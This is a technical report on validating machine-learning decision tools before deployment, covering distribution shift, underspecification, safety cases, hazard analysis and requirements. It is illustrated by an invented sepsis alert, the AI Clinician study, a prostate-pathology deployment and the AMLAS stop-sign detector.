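# Validating machine-learning decision tools before deployment: safety arguments, stress tests and systems that change in use

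## What validation has to show, and why learned behaviour is hard to predict

A decision tool is a system whose output makes, recommends or triggers a decision about a person or a machine. Many now contain a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Validation before deployment means gathering reasons to believe that the tool will behave acceptably in use. The developer needs these reasons, and in regulated fields an outside authority does too. Learned tools are harder to validate than most software, partly because nobody has a full description of what the tool should do, and partly because the tool, its users and its surroundings can all change after testing.

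Hospitals use clinical alerts, in which software monitors a patient's record and notifies a nurse or doctor when the readings suggest trouble. A bank or benefits office may use a score to rank applicants by the estimated chance that they will default or that a claim is wrong, and an official or an automatic rule then acts on the score. In a self-driving car, a perception system turns camera images into a list of objects and positions, which other software uses to brake or steer. These tools differ most in how much human judgement comes between the output and the action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes a spectrum in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, from assistive products, which inform a person who decides, to autonomous products, which act alone, as when software picks out normal X-rays and writes the reports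 without a radiologist.

### Training, testing and an invented example

Most of these tools come from supervised learning, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as follows. The developer collects pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as an image or a patient's record, and each y is the recorded right answer. Some unknown function f connects them, so that y = f(x). Training looks for a function h that approximates f. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's answers are from the recorded ones. The developer wants the model to generalise, which means giving good answers on inputs not used in training.

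Developers hold back part of the data to estimate how well a model generalises. They use training data to set the parameters, tuning data to choose among a few candidate models, and test data, which played no part in either step, to measure the chosen model's performance. Machine-learning researchers often call the tuning data "validation data". The FDA avoids that usage because its regulations give "validation" a different meaning.

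A good score on test data supports a narrow claim. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of cases arising in the same way. The contract does not cover performance for a particular patient, in a small subgroup or at another hospital in the same city.

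An example is an invented alert for sepsis, a disordered response to infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. The review *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* (2025) reports an estimated 11 million sepsis-related deaths in 2017, about a fifth of all deaths worldwide, and notes that guidelines call for treatment within an hour once septic shock sets in. An early warning could therefore be very valuable. In this example, the alert scores 50,000 admissions a year, and sepsis develops in 4% of them, or 2,000. The alert must catch at least 80% of those cases, and at least 20% of its alerts must be right. With one alert per patient, a version that just meets both requirements catches 1,600 cases, misses 400 and raises 6,400 false alarms.

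### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where it will be used. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, describes verification as "The system was built right". The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) ties validation to whether engineers are building the right product. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, quotes an international standard that ties validation to "a specific intended use or application".

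The invented sepsis alert could pass verification and fail validation. Suppose it catches the required 80% of cases and one alert in five is correct, but most of the correct alerts arrive after doctors have started antibiotics. The alert would then meet both written requirements but help very few patients.

The gap between a written requirement and a need is an old problem. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) argues that it is particularly hard to show that a specification matches the need, because people describe their needs badly and leave out what they have never put into words. She recalls visiting a chemical plant whose owners had just moved all monitoring into a central control room. They gained less control than they expected because experienced operators had been noticing trouble as they walked the plant, from a new smell, a changed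 sound or a whiff of oil, and nobody had thought to include these signs in the requirements.

### What happens when data replace the specification

Machine learning makes this old gap normal. In conventional development, a specification defines what the program should do with each class of input, and a tester checks the program against it. Paterson and colleagues explain that for a learned model, representative data sets replace the detailed specification. Developers choose learning where they cannot write the rule. For example, a single high-definition video frame holds over six million values, and no engineer can specify which combinations of them show a stop sign. The data sets cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs.

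Developers can still write requirements about results. In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to locate a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres of the car, and to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. Developers can partly verify a system against such requirements, but the requirements limit only how often errors occur, not the conditions in which they occur. A detector that missed every sign seen against a low sun could meet the 95% requirement if such frames were rare in the test set. Validation is also difficult, because the test set has to represent the conditions of use and nobody can list everything a car will encounter on public roads.

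*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for learned systems that control physical machines, finds that where requirements do exist, they are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports, unstated expectations and experts' knowledge. Even meeting every requirement placed on a model would not be enough, because verifying a component does not verify its interactions with other components, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy). In the vehicle that Paterson and colleagues describe, for example, the detector feeds a database of limited size, which has to merge and discard entries. The database could lose a correctly detected stop sign before it reaches the braking software.

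Engineers disagree about how much of this to blame on learning. Koopman, quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), holds that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the V-shaped plan of conventional engineering, in which each level of specification on the way down has a matching level of testing on the way up. Careful work on the way down gives engineers a strong prior belief that the system is safe, and the tests then confirm or refute it. *What's Really Different with AI?* replies that open surroundings cause much of the trouble for automated driving, whatever kind of software is used. That seems right but incomplete. Hand-written software would also encounter streets that nobody had listed, but an engineer can read its code to work out what it will do in a case that no test covered, which isn't possible with the parameters of a large trained model. Either way, the developer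 has to state the operating conditions, meaning the people, places, inputs and circumstances for which the tool is supposed to work.

### Four sources of unpredictable behaviour

A tool that passed its tests can still surprise its developers because of distribution shift, underspecification, interaction with users, or changes to the model after release. Distinguishing these causes is useful because their remedies differ.

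Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was developed on and those it is used on. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, because it was firing spuriously. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) discuss the case in a letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, whose signatories include the chair of the hospital's AI committee. They attribute the spurious alerts to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts elsewhere. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it.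 Total daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Their count shows that the burden of alerts grew, but the claim that the model also became less accurate rests on the judgement of the Michigan clinicians.

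Underspecification means that one training procedure can yield many models that score alike on ordinary tests but behave differently elsewhere. In the invented sepsis alert, one training run might produce a model that relies on blood results, and another a model that relies on how often nurses order blood tests. Both catch 80% of cases on the held-back data, so a developer who looks only at that score cannot tell which model the training has produced. On a ward where nurses order fewer tests, the two models perform differently. D'Amour and colleagues treat underspecification as a separate cause of failure because a mismatch between development and use would, by itself, be expected to hurt both models in the same way. In their experiments, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off the training, produced such differences.

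Users change their behaviour when a tool is introduced, even if the model and the patients stay the same. The letter from Finlayson and colleagues describes radiologists who came to rely too much on software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and became worse at detecting disease themselves. Users can also trust a tool too little. Nurses might learn to dismiss the invented sepsis alert because four out of five of its alerts are false, and a test on stored records would miss this because it involves no nurses.

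The last source is a deliberate change to the released model. People easily underrate such changes, even in software that involves no learning. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an updated configuration file, and a flaw in it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By Shaw's account, the company's first analysis was essentially that it had validated its last code release in February and had released only data since then. That distinction is even less reassuring for a learned model, because new training data can change what the model does without any change to the code. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, give a toy example in which an updated model performs well on the newest cases but worse than its predecessor on older ones. If patients of the older kind still need care, the update has made their care worse.

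### Locked, adaptive and continually learning models

How much a model may change after release depends on its type. A locked model gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive model changes in distinct, numbered versions. A continually learning model keeps updating itself from the cases it handles, without separate versions. The FDA's glossary treats "adaptive" and "continual" as synonyms, but Burgon and colleagues, who work at the same agency, reserve "adaptive" for models with versions. Their narrower sense is more useful for validation because each version gives evaluators a fixed object to test, whereas a continually learning model may have changed by the time the test results come in.

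Locking a model prevents untested changes to the model, but the conditions in which it is used can still change. Hospitals replace their equipment, doctors adopt new treatments, and a routine update to the records system can change what a variable means without changing its name. A locked model continues to process its inputs in the same way despite these changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) gives a rough estimate of the effect of time by applying a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 admissions, the older model missed one more of the 11 patients with sepsis than it would have in its own period, and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

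The same can happen to the invented sepsis alert without any change in its code. Suppose a new virus leaves many more of the admitted patients with fevers. Admissions stay at 50,000 and sepsis cases at 2,000, and the locked alert still catches 1,600 of them, but its false alarms double from 6,400 to 12,800. Only 1,600 of its 14,400 alerts are now correct, or about 11%, which is below the required 20%.

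### The safety case

No single test deals with all of this, so safety engineers assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are the best-known form of argument-based assurance, which justifies confidence in a system by linking explicit claims to evidence through stated reasoning. The usual definition of a safety case comes from a British defence standard, but the practice is older. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators were moving away from detailed rules, which lag behind a fast-changing industry, and began to set goals and leave operators to show how they met them. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases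 after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988.

Safety cases have a mixed record. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review drew attention to how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. Critics add that there is no robust evidence for using safety cases to regulate. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

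## Writing down what the tool must do and what would count as failure

Before anyone can argue that a decision tool is acceptably safe, its developer has to write down what the tool is for, who will use it and where, and what would count as failure. The developer starts with a description in words and turns it into numerical requirements that can be tested. This takes judgements about the field, such as medicine or driving, that machine-learning engineers cannot make alone. Every later test can miss a mistake made at this stage, because the tests only check the tool against the written requirements.

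### Intended use and operating conditions

A statement of intended use names the decision that the tool supports, the people who make it, and the point at which they see the output. The last detail is easy to overlook. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) follows a British hospital's introduction of the Paige Prostate Suite, software that examines digital images of biopsy slides. One part labels each slide as benign or suspicious, and another grades any cancer. The FDA approved the first part only as a second read, in which pathologists look at the output after reaching their own diagnosis. The British and European approvals also allow pathologists to see the output while they are still deciding, and the hospital used it that way. A wrong output is probably more dangerous then, because the pathologist has not yet formed an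 opinion that could contradict it.

Operating conditions need the same detail. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, the angle of glare, the brightness of the surroundings, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each condition has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. The list does not include snow, so a claim based on the list would not cover a snowy road. For the invented sepsis alert, the developer would name the wards and age groups, the records system, the usual wait for blood results, and the share of patients who develop sepsis, which strongly affects how many alerts are correct.

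### Hazards and the tool's part in them

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm and to which the tool may contribute. To find hazards, Jia and colleagues mapped the path of a biopsy from the patient to the final diagnosis. A team of clinicians, machine-learning specialists and safety engineers then considered what would happen if the tool's output were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. They identified eight hazards, including a cancerous slide that the software labels benign, a benign slide that it labels suspicious, and a late output.

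The same prompts work for the invented sepsis alert. The alert may fail to go off for a patient who develops sepsis, or go off for one who doesn't have it. It may come after treatment has begun, or appear in the wrong patient's record. Jia and colleagues found no practical meaning for "early" in their case, but a sepsis alert can come too early. If it comes two days before any symptom, a nurse may examine the patient, find nothing and dismiss the next alert.

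The team must then trace how each hazard could lead to harm. In the prostate case, a mislabelled slide may not mean a missed cancer, because the hospital prepares more than one slide from each biopsy sample, most patients have several samples, and a pathologist examines them all. A late output matters little because pathologists can work without it. Some causes lie outside the model. The hospital insisted on removing patients' identities before images reached the software, which created a new risk of matching results to the wrong patient, so staff opened each patient's results through a unique link.

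Jia and colleagues rated each hazard for probability and severity, then used a table to combine the two into a risk level. They gave a cancerous slide labelled benign a "low" probability and a "significant" severity, meaning death or permanent harm, which made it a "moderate" risk. But their scheme describes a moderate risk as one where non-serious injury is possible, which hardly fits a missed cancer. They also attached no number to "low". Such ratings help a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but they do not determine how many missed cancers would be too many.

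### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

Paterson and colleagues show how to derive a numerical requirement for the stop-sign detector. They work out an acceptable chance of missing any one sign from how many signs a careful and competent driver might miss in 1,000 miles and how many the car will meet over that distance. The camera's frame rate and the design of the car's decision software then determine how many frames the detector must find the sign in. The car's maximum speed and worst-case braking determine how far away the detector must find it. The detector must therefore be correct in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Separately, its estimate of the sign's position must be within 1.2 metres.

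The step from signs to frames is the weak point. Missing 5% of frames is harmless if the misses are scattered, because every sign still appears in many other frames. But if the misses are concentrated on particular signs, the detector could miss one sign in twenty entirely. The developer could address this by also limiting the share of signs that are never detected.

Paterson and colleagues then merge their requirements into one score, mean average precision, with a pass mark of 0.90. The score reflects missed signs, false detections and how closely a sign's predicted outline matches the real one, so an improvement in one can offset a decline in another. They acknowledge that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, and that the developer must still show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets the original requirements. It seems simpler to test those requirements separately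 and use the combined score only to compare models.

For the invented sepsis alert, the main hazards are missed cases and false alerts. The first requirement is that at least 80% of true cases set off an alert, a share known as sensitivity. People who approve this requirement should also be told that it allows up to 400 missed cases a year, because a number of patients is harder to approve without thinking than a percentage.

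The second requirement is that the hit rate, the share of alerts that are right, must be at least 20%. With 1,600 true alerts, this allows at most 1,600 / 0.20 = 8,000 alerts a year, or about 22 a day. At most 6,400 of these can be false, so at least 41,600 of the 48,000 patients who do not develop sepsis must set off no alert. The alert's specificity, which is the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, must therefore be at least about 86.7%.

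The general formula shows why this figure depends on the operating conditions. If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

hit rate = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

Suppose the hospital installs the same alert in a unit where only 1% of patients develop sepsis. Among 10,000 patients there, it would raise 80 true alerts and 1,320 false ones, so fewer than 6% of its alerts would be right. The alert would fail its requirement even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

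The developer also has to define what counts as a caught case. Counting only alerts that reach staff before treatment begins excludes correct alerts that come too late to help.

### Where the pass mark comes from

Deciding whether 400 missed cases are acceptable requires a standard as well as arithmetic, and a common one is that the tool must do at least as well as current practice. French railway engineers apply this rule to new technical systems, and developers of automated vehicles compare their vehicles with human drivers. The rule is easy to explain to the public, and it does not rule out a useful tool merely because the tool makes mistakes. However, somebody has to measure current practice and choose the comparator. A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average that includes tired and drunk drivers. For the invented alert, the hospital would need to know how many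 of the 2,000 cases its staff already recognise in time. Even if they recognise 1,700, an alert that catches 1,600 could be valuable if it catches many of the 300 they overlook, so the useful comparison is between staff with the alert and staff without it.

An absolute limit is clear and does not depend on current practice, which may be poor. One version requires that a new technology not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face. But someone has to justify the number, and a very low permitted failure rate may be beyond what a learned model can achieve or a developer can test.

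British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This suits a fast-moving technology, because the standard rises as better methods become available. But it is not enough by itself, because a sign reader that gets one stop sign in 200 wrong might be the best anyone can build and still be unfit to control a car. The British approach therefore also sets an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

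The strongest case is for combining these approaches. A fixed limit can block an unfit tool, evidence about current practice can help justify that limit, and a developer whose tool passes still has a duty to reduce risk further. In the invented example, suppose an inexpensive change would raise sensitivity from 80% to 84% without adding false alerts. The tool would then catch 80 more patients a year, and the developer would have no good reason to leave the change out.

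The developer should set the pass mark, whatever its source, before seeing any test results. Otherwise a team whose sepsis alert catches 77% of cases will be tempted to decide that 75% is enough. The developer should also set the definitions behind the number in advance, because a small change in what counts as sepsis can turn a failure into a pass.

### The AI Clinician: a historical case

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied several of these steps to a real system, the AI Clinician. Developed at Imperial College London, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest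 total reward. The program learned from records of clinicians' past decisions, with a positive reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a negative one if the patient died.

Doctors do not agree on the best doses, so Festor and colleagues defined doses that seemed clearly dangerous. With expert clinicians, they wrote four hazardous scenarios, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They then looked for these scenarios among 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury, and central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart.

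| Patient's condition | Hazardous choice | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians made the hazardous choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
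| Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

In total, Festor and colleagues report 21,489 unsafe choices by clinicians, or 2.2% of all decision points, against 20,079 by the original AI Clinician. The table's four counts for clinicians add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Festor and colleagues do not explain the difference, although some decisions may fall under two scenarios. The original model made significantly fewer unsafe choices than clinicians in three scenarios. The difference was not significant in the third row of the table, which has only 661 decision points.

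Festor and colleagues then changed the reward, subtracting 30 points whenever a recorded decision matched one of the scenarios. They had found by trial and error that this penalty was enough to change the policy. After retraining, the model made 18,929 unsafe choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians and about 6% fewer than the original model.

This is good evidence that a written list of hazards can change what a learned policy recommends, but much weaker evidence that patients would be safer. The retraining and the evaluation used the same four definitions, and the reported counts come from the training data. Many unsafe choices also remain. The penalty only discourages the four choices, whereas a simple rule could block them completely. But that rule would also block them for the patients who need them.

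There is no agreed threshold for low or high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their comparison over a range of thresholds. They also concede that clinicians may have made some "unsafe" choices deliberately. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Some patients were probably near the end of life, and certain patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. A lower count therefore means that fewer decisions matched the scenarios, and some of the avoided decisions may have been good care. The significance test also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats decisions as independent although many concern the same patient.

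The study also estimated each policy's value, the total reward it would be expected to earn. The median was 99.5 for the original model, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. These estimates come from records of patients treated by clinicians, since nobody had followed either model's advice. They also depend on the chosen reward. The retrained model's value includes the new penalties, so some drop was to be expected, and the drop from 99.5 to 90 does not measure a change in survival.

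Other hazards lie outside the four scenarios. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, had already pointed out that the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states when choosing a dose, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressors that go against usual practice. Festor and colleagues mention the danger of rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure. The University of York's project page, *Safety of the AI clinician*, refers to five unsafe scenarios, but the published study has four.

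The system's later progress has been slow. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, which announced the original model, reported plans for hospital trials and a commercial product. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the researchers then showed off-duty intensive-care clinicians the system's recommendations for batches of patient data. The next study, listed there as "not yet enrolling", would run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a large randomised trial. Another copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, gives the status as unknown and the last update as 28 February 2023. The registry doesn't show whether the bedside study took place.

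### How a requirement goes wrong

Requirements often rely on a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what matters. Two of the AI Clinician's scenarios use central venous pressure to judge whether a patient has too much or too little fluid in the circulation. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy, but the closest one available in their data. A model trained to avoid these scenarios may recommend less fluid for patients with a high reading, even if they don't have too much. The developer should record why the proxy is acceptable and in which patients it is likely to mislead.

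An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 sepsis cases in the invented example are in patients taking steroids, which can suppress fever. An alert that catches 1,520 of the other 1,800 cases (84%) but only 80 of these 200 (40%) still catches 1,600 cases overall and passes. A separate pass mark for patients on steroids would expose the failure. But each additional group needs its own test cases, so clinicians have to choose groups where they have a specific reason to expect trouble.

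Finally, a hazard may become clear only in use. Paterson and colleagues report that introducing the prostate tool revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. Their example is the tissue map, an overlay that fogs out the areas of a slide that the software does not flag as suspicious. The software may correctly label a slide as cancerous but fog out part of the tumour. Jia and colleagues, who carried out the hospital analysis, make a weaker claim. The developer's hazard log already had a general entry for false measurement or grading of cancer, and the hospital analysis produced more precise versions of it. Three of these concern the tissue map, which was not in the version that the FDA approved.

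The map also reduces the risk that a pathologist will be misled by the single spot the software marks as most likely to contain cancer. In an earlier study without the map, one pathologist correctly judged a slide to be cancerous, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the marked spot was benign. The map makes this mistake less likely by showing every suspicious area, but it can also be wrong. On one slide at the hospital where the marked spot was benign, the map correctly showed a 0.6 mm area of cancer elsewhere but also wrongly marked some benign tissue.

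Verrill, who led the wider hospital study, says in the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) that the study provides "vital evidence" for a safe roll-out. Jia and colleagues, two of whom work for Paige, rate the severity of a misplaced spot as negligible because, in their experience of the current version, pathologists still find the cancer. They accept that their observation period was limited and that they would have to revise the rating if pathologists searched the rest of the slide less carefully.

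## Building the argument that the tool is safe enough to use

Once the developer has written the requirements, they need to explain why the evidence shows that the tool meets them, and why a tool that meets them is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out this reasoning, so that a hospital or regulator can disagree with a particular step. If the developer provides only test results, readers have to work out for themselves which result supports which conclusion.

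### The parts of an argument

The top claim is what the developer wants others to accept. The context defines what the claim covers, including the operating conditions. A strategy is how the developer divides the top claim into sub-claims, for instance one for each hazard. The developer keeps dividing until each sub-claim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test result, to support it directly. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without evidence.

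Here is a small argument for the invented sepsis alert. The test results in it are invented too.

- Claim 1: The sepsis alert is acceptably safe for use on the hospital's adult wards.
  - Context: The wards have 50,000 admissions a year, and 4% of these patients develop sepsis. A nurse sees each alert and decides what to do.
  - Strategy: Deal separately with missed or late alerts, false alerts and ignored alerts.
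  - Claim 2: In at least 80% of sepsis cases, the alert reaches staff before treatment begins.
    - Assumption: Blood results enter the patient's record within two hours of the sample.
    - Evidence: On a year of stored records, the alert came in time in 1,660 of 2,000 cases (83%).
  - Claim 3: At least 20% of alerts are for patients who develop sepsis.
    - Evidence: On the same records, 1,660 of 7,900 alerts were for such patients (21%).
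  - Claim 4: Nurses examine the patient within 30 minutes after at least 85% of alerts.
    - Evidence: In a trial on four wards, they did so after 90% of alerts.

Suppose that after the release the hospital closes its laboratory and sends its samples to another city, so blood results now take six hours. The alert still goes off for the same patients, but in 500 of the 1,660 cases it comes after doctors have begun treatment. It is in time for only 1,160 of the 2,000 cases, or 58%, so Claim 2 is false. Claim 1 is then no longer supported, because the strategy needs all three sub-claims.

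Claim 3 still holds, but only because the developer's wording counts an alert as right even if it comes too late. If alerts also had to be timely, only 1,160 of the 7,900 (less than 15%) would count as right, and Claim 3 would fail as well. Claim 4 is now doubtful, because the nurses in the trial were responding to timely alerts and may respond more slowly when many alerts concern patients who are already on antibiotics.

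The evidence for Claim 2 is still true, since the alert caught 83% of cases in the stored records, but the hospital can no longer infer from those records what will happen on its wards, because that inference depended on the laboratory's speed. If the developer had not written the assumption down, the managers who closed the laboratory would have had no reason to think about the sepsis alert. It would be better still to treat the assumption as another claim, support it with the laboratory's records of its turnaround times, and make somebody responsible for checking it.

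### Two ways of writing an argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way of drawing an argument as a diagram. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution", and strategies, context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. One kind of line connects a goal to whatever supports it, and another connects it to the context in which it holds. Engineers can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show that its support is still missing.

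The claims-arguments-evidence form (CAE) has only three main parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as something that establishes trustworthy facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For Claim 2 above, the rule might be that next year's patients, staff and laboratory will resemble those in the stored records. Writing this down could prompt the developer to ask whether the laboratory will change.

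Industry uses GSN widely, and the University of York's methods for machine learning rely on it. Other researchers have used CAE for autonomous vehicles and, more recently, for very capable general-purpose models. The choice seems to depend more on what writers and reviewers are used to than on the type of system, because both can express the same reasoning. GSN suits a large case in which many claims share context and assumptions. CAE is easier to write as ordinary text and suits a case where the main dispute is about what a test result proves.

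Developers usually start from a reusable argument pattern, which is an argument with gaps for the details of a particular system, such as "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't apply can be dangerous. A developer who used a pattern for road signs to argue that a sepsis alert is safe could easily fill every gap and still leave out the problem of late blood results.

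### AMLAS and the stop-sign detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a model's safety case while the model is being developed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its patterns and activities, and a 2025 journal article by Paterson and colleagues uses the stop-sign detector as the worked example. AMLAS is mainly intended for supervised learning done offline, meaning that training ends before release. It was designed for image classifiers and similar models, not generative ones.

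The method has six stages, and each produces one part of the argument.

| Stage | Claim to support | Main documents and evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements given to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component; the list of safety requirements |
| Requirements | The model's numerical requirements correctly express those safety requirements | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the numbers |
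| Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Reasons for the data requirements; checks of the data against them |
| Learning | The developers built the model in a suitable way | A log of design decisions; internal test results |
| Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Test results, mathematical proofs and reasons for the choice of test data |
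| Deployment | The component still meets its safety requirements once installed | Checks of the hardware and software; integration tests; a log of assumptions |

Developers may have to go through some stages more than once. If verification shows that the detector fails in certain conditions, they may have to collect more data, train a new model or reconsider the requirement.

Scoping depends on work done outside AMLAS. Suppose a stop sign on a motorway exit applies only to cars that are leaving. If the detector puts the sign in the wrong place, the car may brake sharply on the main carriageway. Vehicle engineers have to identify such hazards before the model's developers can control them. Developers who follow AMLAS therefore write down the assumption that the engineers found the right safety requirements. That assumption is unsupported unless someone also writes a safety case for the whole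 vehicle that justifies it.

The scope must also describe how people will use the tool's output. Hawkins and colleagues note that the safety requirements for cancer-screening software depend on how closely an independent clinician examines its output. A developer who expects careful checking can accept more errors from the software, but this becomes a mistake if busy clinicians start to accept its answers without checking them.

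At the requirements stage, developers may set a measurable requirement that doesn't capture the need behind it. The detector must place a stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, but its developers measure how well its outline of the sign in the image overlaps the correct one. They need to show that any detector with position errors above 1.2 metres would fail the overlap test. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show the reverse, that a detector with too little overlap also breaks the distance limit. That would show that the overlap test isn't needlessly strict, but not that it is strict enough.

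A sign looks only about 1.5% smaller from 81.2 metres than from 80 metres. If the car estimated distance from the size of the sign's outline, it could place the sign 1.2 metres too far away even when the outline overlapped the correct one by 97%.

For the data stage, Paterson and colleagues check that the data resemble the data the tool will process in use (relevance), have correct labels (accuracy), cover the listed operating conditions (completeness) and contain enough examples of each class (balance). In the worked example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that don't appear on British roads. They also find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

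Both repairs could satisfy the written data requirements without solving the real problem. Even with the German signs removed, the images still show German junctions and traffic driving on the right. Synthetic rain fills a gap in the list of conditions, but it doesn't show how the detector performs with water on the lens unless somebody has compared the synthetic images with real ones.

A balanced test set can also make an alert look more reliable than it will be in use. If the invented sepsis alert just meets its two requirements, 20% of its alerts are right on the wards. On a test set with 1,000 sepsis patients and 1,000 others, the same alert would produce 800 true alerts and about 133 false ones, so about 86% would be right. A balanced set can help a model learn a rare condition, but it is unsuitable for estimating how often nurses will see a false alert.

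For the learning stage, the developers log their choices and the reasons for them. Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it successfully for automated driving. They suggest starting from a model trained for a self-driving truck because a truck and a car meet similar scenes. This reasoning is sensible, but tests on the car still need to confirm it.

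The developers train many candidates and keep those that pass the internal tests. They then look for a model that no other candidate beats on missed signs without doing worse on false detections. Several models may qualify, so the developers still have to decide how much worse it is to miss a sign than to detect one that isn't there. They should record that decision because it is about safety, even though it looks technical. The weakness of this stage is that the log records why the developers chose a model, but not what the model has learned. Because of underspecification, two candidates with the same internal test scores may behave differently on the road.

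### The fog test

Verification has to be independent of development, so the developers don't see the verification data until they consider the model ready for release. The people who collect these data look for realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This is a good way to find failures, but it makes the overall score hard to interpret. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of deliberately difficult frames might find it in 99% of ordinary ones. The 95% requirement applies to the frames the car will encounter in use, so the developers also need a representative sample, or a way to adjust the score for the high share of difficult cases.

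Paterson and colleagues use fog to illustrate how developers assemble one piece of verification evidence. The evidence is meant to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent driver. The developers write a mathematical model of fog, with density set by a number, ε, and apply it to the verification images. As ε rises, they record the detector's mean average precision, the combined score with a pass mark of 0.90. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below the pass mark once ε exceeds 0.5.

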